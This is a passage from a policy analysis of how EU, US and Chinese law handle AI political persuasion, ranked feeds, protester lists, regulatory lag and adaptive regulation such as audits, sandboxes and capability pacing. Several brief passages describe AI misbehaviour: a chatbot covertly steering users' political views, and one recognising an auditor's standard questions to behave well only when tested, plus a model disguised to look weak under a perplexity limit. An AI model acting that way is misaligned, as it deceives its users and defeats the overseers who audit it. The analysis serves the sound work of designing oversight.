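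The GDPR applies when a firm uses a prediction about an identifiable person, but it does not stop the firm from learning general patterns from anonymous data. Kasy considers individual rights inadequate for this reason. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that a proposal to amend the GDPR was still in the legislative process in July 2026.

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish the main criteria their recommender systems use to rank content, and bars them from using sensitive data to profile people for targeted advertising. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, and assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

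A separate 2024 regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. Advertisers may target political advertisements online only with data they collected from the people concerned, who must have explicitly consented. They may not profile people using sensitive data such as political opinions. Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data without consent would clearly break these rules.

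The European Commission proposed another law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026, but Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions. The Act would forbid any trader to use an online interface likely to deceive or manipulate consumers (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The Digital Services Act currently applies such a rule only to platforms.

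The proposal is weaker on prediction. It would ban harmful personalised prices only if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable, and traders would not have to find out. A seller whose model set higher prices for confused customers, without labelling them as confused, might therefore escape the ban. The Commission's impact assessment favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on advertising does not contain one. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) say in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that it remains to be examined whether the proposal protects consumers well against personalised prices and AI agents. The proposal covers only commerce, so it would not restrict political persuasion.

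### The United States and China

The main American rule is a federal law that has banned "unfair or deceptive" business practices since 1938. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. This test works much better for hidden fees than for hidden political slant.

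A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has set a price using their personal data. The EU has required a similar notice since 2022. Neither rule stops a seller from charging each customer close to the most they would pay. A California law in force since January 2026 targets competitors' use of shared pricing software to restrain trade, rather than personalised prices.

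China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, address influence most directly. They forbid companies to design algorithms that addict users, or to use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. Users must be able to switch off personalised recommendations. Companies whose algorithms could sway public opinion must register them with the authorities, and may not manipulate rankings to influence opinion online.

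The same rules require companies to promote "mainstream" values, which in practice the Communist Party defines. They limit a company's power over its feed largely by giving that power to the state, so a law can keep pace with technology and still concentrate power.

### A chatbot that covertly favours a policy

Suppose a company secretly instructs its chatbot to argue for universal basic income, as Velez and colleagues did in their field experiment. In the EU, the ban on manipulation seems the obvious rule to apply. Under the Commission's guidelines, persuasion is transparent while manipulation is usually covert, so a regulator could plausibly call the hidden instruction a manipulative technique.

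It would be much harder to prove that the instruction materially distorted behaviour. In the experiment, the instruction barely moved opinions. An openly persuasive conversation moved them much more but would be easier to defend as lawful persuasion.

The requirement of significant harm is even harder to meet. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and mention harm to society mainly as something that may accompany these. Someone who comes to favour basic income has not suffered any of them. A regulator also cannot just add up tiny effects on millions of people. The number of people affected counts towards significance, but the guidelines always require the effect on individuals to be material and significant.

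Kommerskollegium's *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade, argues that EU law has a blind spot because it focuses on identifiable harm to individuals, while influence by AI can accumulate from many small acts that are each lawful. It compares the problem to that of chemicals, which the EU regulated substance by substance before adopting a broader system for managing the risks of widespread exposure. The comparison is imperfect because no regulator could neutrally decide which changes of political opinion are harmful, whereas toxicologists can agree that a dose is poisonous.

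The regulation on political advertising avoids this problem because it does not require harm. It covers messages designed to influence a vote or the making of a law, if someone pays for them or an organisation produces them in-house. A chatbot's hidden arguments might qualify, and the company would then have to label them. A regulator would need to prove that the company designed the answers to influence voting or lawmaking. A written instruction would be strong evidence, but the company could more easily claim that a slant introduced through post-training was accidental. It is also unsettled whether a chatbot's answer counts as an advertisement.

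In the United States, the FTC could act if the company had promised that its chatbot was neutral and the promise mattered to customers. Without such a promise, the case would be weak, and the company would argue that the First Amendment protects its political speech.

### A feed that favours a party

The Digital Services Act doesn't prohibit a platform from changing the weights in its ranking system to help one political party. But the platform would break the law if it hid one of its main ranking criteria, or failed to assess a foreseeable risk to an election and take reasonable steps to reduce it.

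The European Commission can demand internal documents and an explanation of the algorithm, so it could easily prove that engineers had given one party's posts a bonus. A ranking rule that applies to every post is harder to challenge. If a company gives replies more weight and one party's angry posts rank higher as a result, it can say that it wanted livelier conversations. Investigators would then need emails or testimony to prove a political aim.

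They could try to prove the risk from its effects, but these are also hard to establish. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X found only a modest, imprecisely measured shift in opinions and no change in party identification. The law sets no threshold at which such an effect becomes an unacceptable risk to an election. Kommerskollegium similarly complains that, for lawful content generally, the Act recognises systemic risks but does not say how much cumulative influence should trigger action.

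American law gives the platform more protection. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment can protect choosing and ordering other people's posts as expression, so a law requiring political balance would probably fail. Campaign finance law forbids corporations to give candidates anything of value, but lets them spend as much as they like independently. The hardest fact to prove would therefore be that the platform had coordinated its change with the campaign.

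### A government list of likely protesters

In the third case, a government uses phone records, purchases and social media to list the people most likely to join a protest. The EU's ban on crime prediction does not cover this list, because peaceful protest is not a crime. The ban does not cover administrative offences either, though the EU's highest court can decide that an offence is criminal in substance even if a government calls it administrative.

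Hungary came close to testing these rules in 2025, when it allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned assemblies, including Budapest Pride. Attending a banned assembly was a petty offence. Tens of thousands of people marched anyway, and the police later said they would not penalise the marchers.

Even where the predicted act is a crime, the ban covers only predictions based "solely" on a profile. Police can lawfully combine a profile with other evidence, which the European Commission says must be "real, substantial and meaningful". A court would have to decide whether, say, one old arrest was enough.

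The ban on social scoring may fit the protester list better. Ranking people by their friends and purchases, then stopping them from boarding trains, would use data from one part of life to punish them in another. A regulator would have to show that the ranking led, or could lead, to that treatment, which would be difficult if officers could cite a different reason each time they stopped someone.

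National security is the biggest gap. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes, even if a private contractor runs them. If the police also used such a system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act would cover that use. The EU's highest court has said that governments cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. But it defines national security to include preventing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's political structures, and a government could say that about a large protest. If such a system puts people on a secret list, they may never find out and so never be able to challenge it.

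Human rights law still limits the records police can keep about people. In 2019 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that British police had violated the privacy of John Catt, a peace activist in his nineties with no criminal convictions, by keeping records in a domestic extremism database of protests he had attended. The case did not involve AI, and the court relied on the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights. But the ruling came more than eight years after Catt first asked the police to delete the records.

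The US Privacy Act of 1974 forbids federal agencies from keeping records of how citizens exercise their First Amendment rights, which include the right to protest. It makes exceptions for records that a statute authorises and for authorised law enforcement activity, so whether an agency could keep a list of protesters would depend on whether it could connect the list to a legitimate investigation. China's data protection law formally covers state bodies, but no independent court or regulator is likely to enforce it against the security services.

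### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) traces the term to the legal scholar Gary Marchant, who wrote in 2011 about successive waves of technical change. A related idea, the Collingridge dilemma, comes from David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

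Recommender systems fit the dilemma. A legislator in 2006 could easily have required chronological feeds but had no evidence that ranking mattered. By the 2023 experiment on X, most users already relied on ranked feeds, and switching the algorithm off did not undo its effects.

The AI Act's history shows how long one law can take.

| Date | Event | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act | 0 |
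| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | 23 |
| May 2024 | The EU adopts the Act | 37 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| February 2025 | The first bans apply | 45 |
| August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 | 52 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models | 63 |
| December 2027 | The postponed high-risk duties apply | 79 |

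The 2021 proposal covered AI systems built for specific purposes and, according to Verfassungsblog, was not written with models like GPT-4 in mind, which can do many things. Legislators had to add rules for them late in the negotiations. The Commission could not enforce those rules until more than three years after GPT-4 came out. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

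But the delay also improved the law. The proposed manipulation ban covered only subliminal techniques intended to distort behaviour, and only physical or psychological harm. The final version added manipulative and deceptive techniques, financial harm, and distortion that nobody intended. If the EU had passed the original text in 2021, the ban would have come years earlier but missed most of what a persuasive chatbot might do.

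Judging a law by its date can also exaggerate the lag. The ban on manipulation applies to any AI system, so once it took effect it covered chatbots that did not exist when the Commission proposed the ban. The rules for general-purpose models lagged because they depended on a technical category that the drafters had not foreseen.

### How long enforcement takes

Regulators often take years to apply rules that already exist. The table gives five prominent cases about influence or personal data.

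| Case | Law | Began | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for watching videos on TikTok Lite | Digital Services Act | April 2024 | TikTok agreed to withdraw the scheme from the EU | Under 4 months |
| Misleading "verified" badges and poor transparency on X | Digital Services Act | December 2023 | €120 million fine | 2 years |
| Amazon enrolling people in Prime without clear consent | US consumer law | June 2023 | $2.5 billion settlement | 2¼ years |
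| Meta's legal basis for personalised advertising | GDPR | May 2018 | €390 million in fines | Over 4½ years |
| LinkedIn's behavioural analysis for advertising | GDPR | May 2018 | €310 million fine | Over 6 years |

These well-known cases vary widely, but they are not a representative sample. The Commission had unusual leverage over TikTok because it threatened to suspend the rewards scheme within days. Both GDPR cases began with complaints in the week the regulation took effect, so the delay was in enforcement rather than legislation. The five cases also cannot show how often companies break these rules undetected.

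Delay can make a breach profitable. Suppose an unlawful practice earns a company *g* a year for *t* years before regulators stop it, and the company has a probability *p* of paying a fine *F*. Ignoring other costs, the practice pays if

*g* × *t* > *p* × *F*.

If breaking the law adds profit worth 1% of annual turnover for five years, the company gains 5% of a year's turnover. The highest fine under the GDPR is normally 4%, so the company would come out ahead even if it paid the maximum. With a 50% chance of paying, it could expect to break even after two years. An order to stop, lawsuits and bad publicity would add to the cost. But Meta's €390 million in fines was less than its current revenue for a single day.

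Sometimes a law changes behaviour before any regulator opens a case. In November 2024, Google announced that it would stop carrying political advertisements in the EU before a new regulation meant to make them transparent applied. Meta made a similar announcement in July 2025. Both said the rules were too difficult or uncertain to comply with, and their withdrawal ended most political advertising on their platforms in the EU.

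Their withdrawal removed a tool for microtargeting voters, though the experiments on targeting and on political advertisements suggest that this has little effect on votes or opinions. Both companies still control how they rank all other content. Parties that can no longer advertise on a platform depend more on its recommender system to reach voters, so the withdrawal may have slightly increased the power of the platforms' owners.

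### Speed or political choice?

Veitch (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, makes the strongest version of the claim that law cannot keep up. *Algorithmic A-Legality* argues that autonomous AI increasingly escapes legal categories altogether. An algorithm is not a legal person, has no intentions a court could recognise and does not fear punishment, so on this view its power is neither legal nor illegal.

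Veitch's argument overstates the problem for the kinds of influence considered here. The company that runs an algorithm can be fined for what the algorithm does, and the EU's manipulation ban makes providers responsible even if the system learned to manipulate by itself. All three test cases involve an identifiable company or government that could be held responsible, and the difficulty is proving harm, purpose or coordination. The argument may fit future AI agents that operate without any owner, but it doesn't fit a chatbot sold by a large company.

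Veitch also cites a more practical explanation from Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission. Enforcement is split among many small, poorly funded agencies, while large companies can operate across borders. Governments also buy surveillance technology from some of these companies, which gives them reasons not to expose how it works. Neither problem depends on how fast AI improves.

Apple, Google and TikTok all told the European Commission that existing EU law covered the harms the new Digital Fairness Act was meant to address, according to *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025). The companies have an interest in avoiding new rules, but they are partly right, because consumer and data protection law already reaches deceptive interfaces and unlawful profiling. The European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act* reports that the Commission blames weak consumer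 protection on insufficient enforcement as well as legal uncertainty.

The AI Act's 2026 amendment is good evidence that political choice matters. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 and it was in force eight months later, whereas the original Act took 39 months. The amendment postponed the high-risk duties before they began to apply, as part of a campaign to simplify EU rules (Heuking, 2026). Amending a law is easier than writing one, but the EU moved quickly here to delay its own rules. Companies had argued that they needed more time because the technical standards were not ready, a reason for delay that faster legislation would not have solved.

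The Digital Fairness Act may be a better example of a real lag. The Commission was already responding to concerns about gaps in consumer law in May 2022, according to RPC's *European Commission consults on the Digital Fairness Act* (2025). If the act takes as long as the AI Act did to enter into force, and then applies 12 months later as proposed, it will start to bind companies in early 2031, almost nine years after May 2022.

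If legislators could pass any law overnight, they could have written rules for general-purpose models within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so slow procedure explains much of the delay in regulating them. But legislators would probably still exempt national security, because governments want the exemption. They would also still have to decide when an attempt to change political opinions becomes unlawful. Democracies find this difficult however much time they have, because a ban broad enough to cover a biased chatbot could also cover a newspaper.

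## Can adaptive regulation keep up?

Under adaptive regulation, also called agile regulation, lawmakers decide in advance when officials must reconsider a rule and on what evidence they may change it. This could shorten the gap between a new technique and a rule that covers it. It would help less with slow enforcement or deliberate exemptions, and it works only if someone outside the AI companies can measure how their systems affect people. No regulator appears to routinely measure the effects of political persuasion by AI systems.

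### Who may change a rule

The speeds in this table are typical rather than guaranteed.

| Design | Who can change the rule | On what evidence | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review clause | The legislature, after officials report | Whatever the report covers | Years |
| Sunset clause | The legislature, which must renew the rule or lose it | Whatever legislators ask for | On a fixed date |
| Delegated rule-making | An agency, within limits that the legislature sets | The agency's studies and consultations | Months to years |
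| Regulatory sandbox | A supervisor, for a few named companies | A supervised trial | Months |
| Threshold | Nobody; a duty starts when a measurement passes a set level | The measurement | At once |
| Continuous audit | A regulator, acting on an auditor's findings | Current data from the company | Days or weeks |
| Licensed private regulator | A private body with a government licence | Its own tests | Weeks or months |

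A review clause guarantees a report, but it doesn't guarantee that the rule will change. Since 1977, US law has required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air-quality standards every five years. The agency set a limit for lead in 1978 and didn't change it until 2008, when it cut the limit by 90%.

Sunset clauses suit surveillance powers better than protections against influence, because a company that disliked a protection could end it just by delaying its renewal. Renewal can also become routine. Congress set several surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act to expire in 2005, then kept extending them until some lapsed in 2020.

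The EU's AI Act delegates some changes to the European Commission. In areas the Act already covers, which include democratic processes, the Commission can add a new use to the list of high-risk systems unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Only the legislature can add to the list of banned practices. If new evidence showed that chatbots were covertly swaying voters, the Commission could therefore require risk management and oversight much sooner than the legislature could pass a ban. But delegation can be slow too. The Digital Services Act, adopted in October 2022, provides for approved researchers to access platforms' data, but the detailed rules for applying took effect three years later.

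Existing thresholds use quantities that are easy to count but don't measure influence. The Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million EU users, and the AI Act does the same for providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

Audits depend on access. METR, an independent evaluator, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they relied on redacted material. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to comparing such arrangements with banking supervision, which works because the government can impose serious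 penalties.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed licensed private regulators in 2019. The government would set the outcomes it wants and license several private bodies to make sure AI companies achieve them, and every AI company would have to hire one. Competition would encourage these bodies to develop better tests, but also to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis, when the sellers of risky securities paid for the ratings.

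### Schrepel's proposal

In *Adaptive Regulation*, the legal scholar Thibault Schrepel (2026) argues that lawmakers should stop trying to write "future-proof" rules. The first draft of the AI Act classified systems by purpose, and legislators could change it to cover general-purpose models only because they had not yet passed it when ChatGPT appeared. Schrepel concludes that broad wording can cover variations on a familiar problem, but not a technology that no longer fits the law's basic categories. The Act's ban on manipulation applies to any AI system, which suggests that a broad prohibition can handle new technology better than a classification can.

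Schrepel's *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025) assesses eight EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024 on 14 criteria, such as whether regulators must collect data on a law's effects and who can propose a revision. It finds that about three-quarters of the laws require some data collection, but only the Digital Services Act provides for something close to real-time monitoring, and only of the largest platforms. Most of the laws set no measurable condition that would force a review. In all eight, only the European Commission can start a revision.

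The AI Act adapts more easily than most laws. The Commission must review the Act's lists of bans and high-risk uses every year, and an AI Board of national representatives can recommend changes. Article 7 allows the Commission to add high-risk uses and to remove those that no longer pose a significant risk. Schrepel (2025) mistakenly criticises the Act for allowing only additions.

The study measures what the laws contain, not how well they adapt in practice. The AI Act's only major revision so far, in 2026, passed through the ordinary legislative process in eight months without needing any of the special procedures for adapting the law. A law could also meet all 14 criteria and still never change if the Commission saw no political advantage in changing it.

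Schrepel's remedy has four parts. The first is modular rules, which keep principles and rights in legislation and put technical details in rules that officials can change quickly. For example, the legislature might forbid covert political influence, and an agency could then update the methods for detecting it.

The second is what Schrepel calls distributed sensing, in which companies would continuously send regulators data that software can process. A platform might report every change to its ranking weights, which X left out when it published its code. Schrepel admits that monitoring lets regulators count the costs of complying with a rule but not see the companies that were never founded because of it. Voters likewise cannot observe how they would have voted without political influence, so public complaints are a poor signal of when to act.

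Third, Schrepel wants more than one body to be able to start a review. For example, member states with at least 35% of the EU's population could demand one together. Germany and France together have about 34%, so they would need another country's support. A small country's government could not start a review alone to punish a platform it disliked. Reviews would also start automatically when an indicator, such as market concentration or the number of harmful incidents, passed a set level.

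The last part is institutional memory shared by regulators in different fields. A steered chatbot can raise questions under AI, data protection, consumer and political advertising law at once. If four agencies each see only one part of the problem, each may decide that it is another agency's responsibility.

### Learning from trials

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser also want rules that change with the evidence. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, they recall that early railway authorities worried that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour and neglected the greater danger of exploding boilers. Lawmakers could be just as wrong about AI. But waiting for certainty is also a decision, because AI changes society in the meantime. They therefore want regulators to act, gather evidence throughout the life of a rule, and keep improving how they learn.

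This is sensible advice, but a regulator can learn only from evidence it can get. Velez and colleagues had to build and run their own chatbot service to find out how one hidden instruction affects users' opinions.

Sandboxes are one way to obtain such evidence. In 2016 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) began letting selected firms test new financial products on a limited number of real customers under its supervision. In 2020 Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements found that firms that entered the sandbox raised about 15% more capital than firms that did not, and that their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. The researchers attribute this partly to investors knowing more about the firms and partly to lower regulatory costs and uncertainty.

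These results show that the sandbox helped firms raise money, but not whether customers were better off or whether the FCA wrote better rules because of what it learned. The FCA chose which applicants to admit, so some of the advantage might come from it picking promising firms, although the researchers tried to allow for such differences.

A persuasion sandbox would need to measure how a product affects users' political opinions and behaviour. For example, a company that wanted to add long-term memory to its chatbot could offer it to a random half of 50,000 consenting users, and outside researchers could compare the two groups after three months. But a company that planned to steer its users secretly would be unlikely to apply to the sandbox.

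Sandboxes can also become a way to avoid regulation. The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* argues that the US bill would create an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation. The FCA's model partly guards against this risk by limiting both the number of customers and the length of the trial. An exemption that covers a company's whole customer base and produces no public data is not really a sandbox.

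### How AI companies treat persuasion

AI companies have set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and have disagreed about whether to include persuasion. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and autonomy. OpenAI would rate each model from low to critical and not release any that still rated above medium after safeguards. In August 2024 it rated GPT-4o's written persuasion just over the threshold for medium.

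In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework's tracked capabilities. It said it would handle the risk through its rules for models and users, including limits on political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. Eight months later, Science published the levers study.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The May 2024 version had no persuasion threshold. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that highly persuasive models posed potential risks, but that it did not yet understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it.

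Companies can revise such frameworks much faster than a legislature can revise a law, but the company that has to meet a threshold also decides whether to keep it.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, limits that freedom somewhat. Signatories must assess their most capable models for four specified risks, including harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Each company still defines how much risk is acceptable. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) counts such codes, along with sandboxes and real-world testing, among the features that could make the Act one of the EU's most adaptive digital laws.

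### A persuasion threshold, worked through

Suppose a law imposed duties on any chatbot that moved opinions by 10 points or more on a 100-point scale in a survey experiment. In the levers study, models moved opinions by an average of 8.3 points when told simply to persuade and 10.6 when told to use facts. Whether the law applied to the same models would therefore depend on the tester's instructions.

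The threshold would also miss effects on what people do, because the chatbots that change opinions most don't necessarily collect the most signatures. And it would overstate the effects of ordinary use, where covert steering had far less effect than an open conversation.

A better test would take place on the live service. The company would randomly give some users the normal service and others a version without the instruction, ranking rule or feature being tested. After several weeks, researchers would compare what the two groups did, such as signing real petitions, registering to vote or giving to campaigns. They would also ask users about their opinions and, after an election, their votes. Nobody would pay users to chat, because that would change how much they used the service.

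The permitted effect should depend on how many people the service reaches. If the law allowed a company to change the choices of at most 0.3% of all voters, then

largest permitted effect on users = 0.3% ÷ share of voters who use the service.

If the limit on a chatbot's effect across all voters were 0.3%, a chatbot that 10% of voters use could have an effect of up to 3 percentage points on its users, but one that 60% use could have an effect of only half a point. The 0.3% is a placeholder, and the actual limit would be a political choice.

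Small effects require large tests. Suppose about half of the people in each group take the action in question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of *d*, researchers need about

*N* = (2.8/*d*)²

people in total, split evenly. For 3 percentage points, that is about 8,700 people, but for half a point it is about 314,000. An academic team could hardly run the larger test. A chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users could, although measuring anything that happens outside its service would cost money.

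The law must also assign the burden of proof. If the limit were half a point, the basic income experiment would have been too imprecise for a regulator to show that the effect exceeded the limit, or for a company to show that it didn't, so whichever side had the burden would lose. If the regulator has it, companies benefit from small, imprecise tests. It would be better to place it on companies above a certain size, because they would then have a reason to run tests large enough to show that their effect is within the limit.

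A company should not choose its own auditor. An independent regulator could assign a licensed auditor to each large service, fund the audits through an industry levy and publish the test method before testing begins. Companies' duties could then increase in stages.

| What starts the duty | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| A tenth of adults use the service | Keep a dated log of political instructions, ranking weights and training changes, and give the auditor access |
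| The auditor finds that answers on a political subject have moved to one side | Explain the change publicly or reverse it |
| A live test cannot rule out an effect above the limit | Switch off the feature until a larger test clears it |

The second stage requires the auditor only to establish that the chatbot's answers have changed. Nobody has to measure persuasion or decide which political view is correct. This stage would have caught the basic income instruction, which left clear traces in the conversations. Because it detects only changes, it is a poor check on a chatbot that has been biased from the start.

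The live test has gaps too. A company that slants a model through post-training may have no otherwise identical model to compare it with. The test would also miss an AI adviser that influences 20 legislators, because 20 is far too few people for a statistical comparison. Records of what the AI recommended would be more useful in that case.

### Objections

Companies may capture a system that depends on their expertise. They know how their models work, they supply most of the data, and they can offer auditors better-paid jobs. Assigning auditors centrally removes the most direct pressure, but companies can still offer them jobs. Schrepel accepts that consulting industry risks capture but argues that regulators who consult nobody make more mistakes. Publishing test data would at least let rivals, journalists and academics dispute a lenient result.

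Frequent changes also create legal uncertainty. If a company needs four months to adapt its feed to each new rule, and the rules change every six months, it complies with the current rule for only two months in six. Schrepel, who warns against replacing inflexible rules with volatile ones, would keep core definitions stable and allow quick changes only to the details. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) argues that regulation, like technology, has harms as well as benefits. That is a reason to measure the effects of a rule as well as those of the product.

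But the distinction between principle and detail is easy to abuse. Whoever can change the 0.3% limit to 3% or 0.03% decides whether the law restrains anybody, even though the limit looks technical. EU law lets the Commission change only "non-essential" elements of an act, and courts can overturn a change that goes further. A legislature could also set a range within which officials may change the limit.

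A company can cheat on a fixed test by programming its product to recognise it. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had done this with diesel cars, which polluted less during emissions tests. A chatbot could similarly behave well when it recognises an auditor's standard questions. Testing on a random sample of real users makes cheating harder, because the company would have to switch off the steering for those users and its engineers would have to know about it. Whistleblower protection would therefore complement the statistical tests by making it safer for those engineers to report the cheating.

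The objection to adaptive regulation that matters most for power concentration is that the regulator belongs to a state that may itself want to influence its citizens, as China's does through its algorithm rules. Live access to feeds and chatbots would show officials what people read and which arguments persuade them. Auditors could reduce the danger by analysing data on the company's own computers and taking away only totals, and the law could forbid them to share anything with the police. A regulator whose members serve long, staggered terms is also harder for one government to take over. None of these safeguards would stop a government that had already taken control of the courts, so giving a regulator such access is riskier in countries where the courts are less independent.

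### Bans and structural limits

A firm ban avoids much of this measurement. A law could forbid companies to give a chatbot undisclosed instructions to favour one side of a political question. Regulators would then have to show that the instruction existed, but not that it had any effect. Such a ban would have covered the basic income instruction, which the AI Act's harm-based ban probably does not. However, a ban on instructions would not cover a slant that the chatbot acquired in training, and American courts might treat it as a restriction on speech.

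Liability in court is another option that needs no regulator. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI companies should remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they comply with regulations. Liability works for a customer who lost money, but a voter whose opinion shifted slightly would struggle to show any loss.

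Structural limits reduce what a company could do with its influence, so nobody has to judge how it uses that influence. If 60% of voters use a chatbot and it moves 1% of those users from one party to another, the margin between the two parties changes by 1.2 points. If five companies each served 12% of voters and only one steered its users this way, the change would be 0.24 points. If all five steered their users the same way, the change would again be 1.2 points.

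Limits on data are less effective on their own. The EU's Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms from combining personal data from different services without consent, and in April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million for not giving users a proper choice. But if fresh data and attention matter most, a platform with a large daily audience would lose little by deleting its old records. Limits on data would probably reduce personalised pricing more than persuasion, because browsing histories seem to help more with pricing.

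Changing market structure is also slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the court did not order remedies until September 2025. Structural limits are still worth having because they do not need updating whenever a new model appears.

### Slowing AI itself

Governments could slow down the technology instead of speeding up the law. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) calls the ability to do this "capability restraint" and treats it as one of three factors in developing AI safely, along with safety progress and risk evaluation. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) calls for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

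Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. It proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, external evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve future ones, and an agency could lengthen it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

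*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is modest because research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both analyses use models from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they do not independently confirm each other. Lifland also describes the uncertainty as high.

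Four months would help an auditor finish a test or an agency update a technical rule, but it is too short to pass a new law on the scale of the AI Act. Lifland thinks reducing the risks to a very low level would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China, and would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible.

The proposal also gives the government power to block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Amodei wants a clear administrative procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. That safeguard matters because a government could use the same power to punish an uncooperative company. Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department in 2026 shows that such conflicts happen. Lifland expects disputed judgements to be unavoidable but would rather leave them to the government than to the companies.

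None of this is law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that US legislation has largely stalled but could move once Democrats take control of Congress in January. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) adds that nobody has settled what "pacing" would mean in practice, so its supporters and opponents often argue about different policies.

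A limit on capability also needs a way to measure it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the word (or part of a word) that actually comes next at each of *N* positions, then

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gave the correct next word a 25% chance would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's figures helps competitors, but considers shared safety measures more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

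Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing the company's own figures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, and points out that it does not reflect later training by reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning.

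Companies could also cheat by making a capable model look weak. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that occurs in ordinary text. An auditor would spot this trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and could then advance very quickly if the limit ended or someone broke it. They still support the proposal as one part of a broader system with competent auditors.

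Perplexity would be a poor guide to a model's persuasiveness, which depends so much on post-training. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. These metrics don't measure influence on users either.

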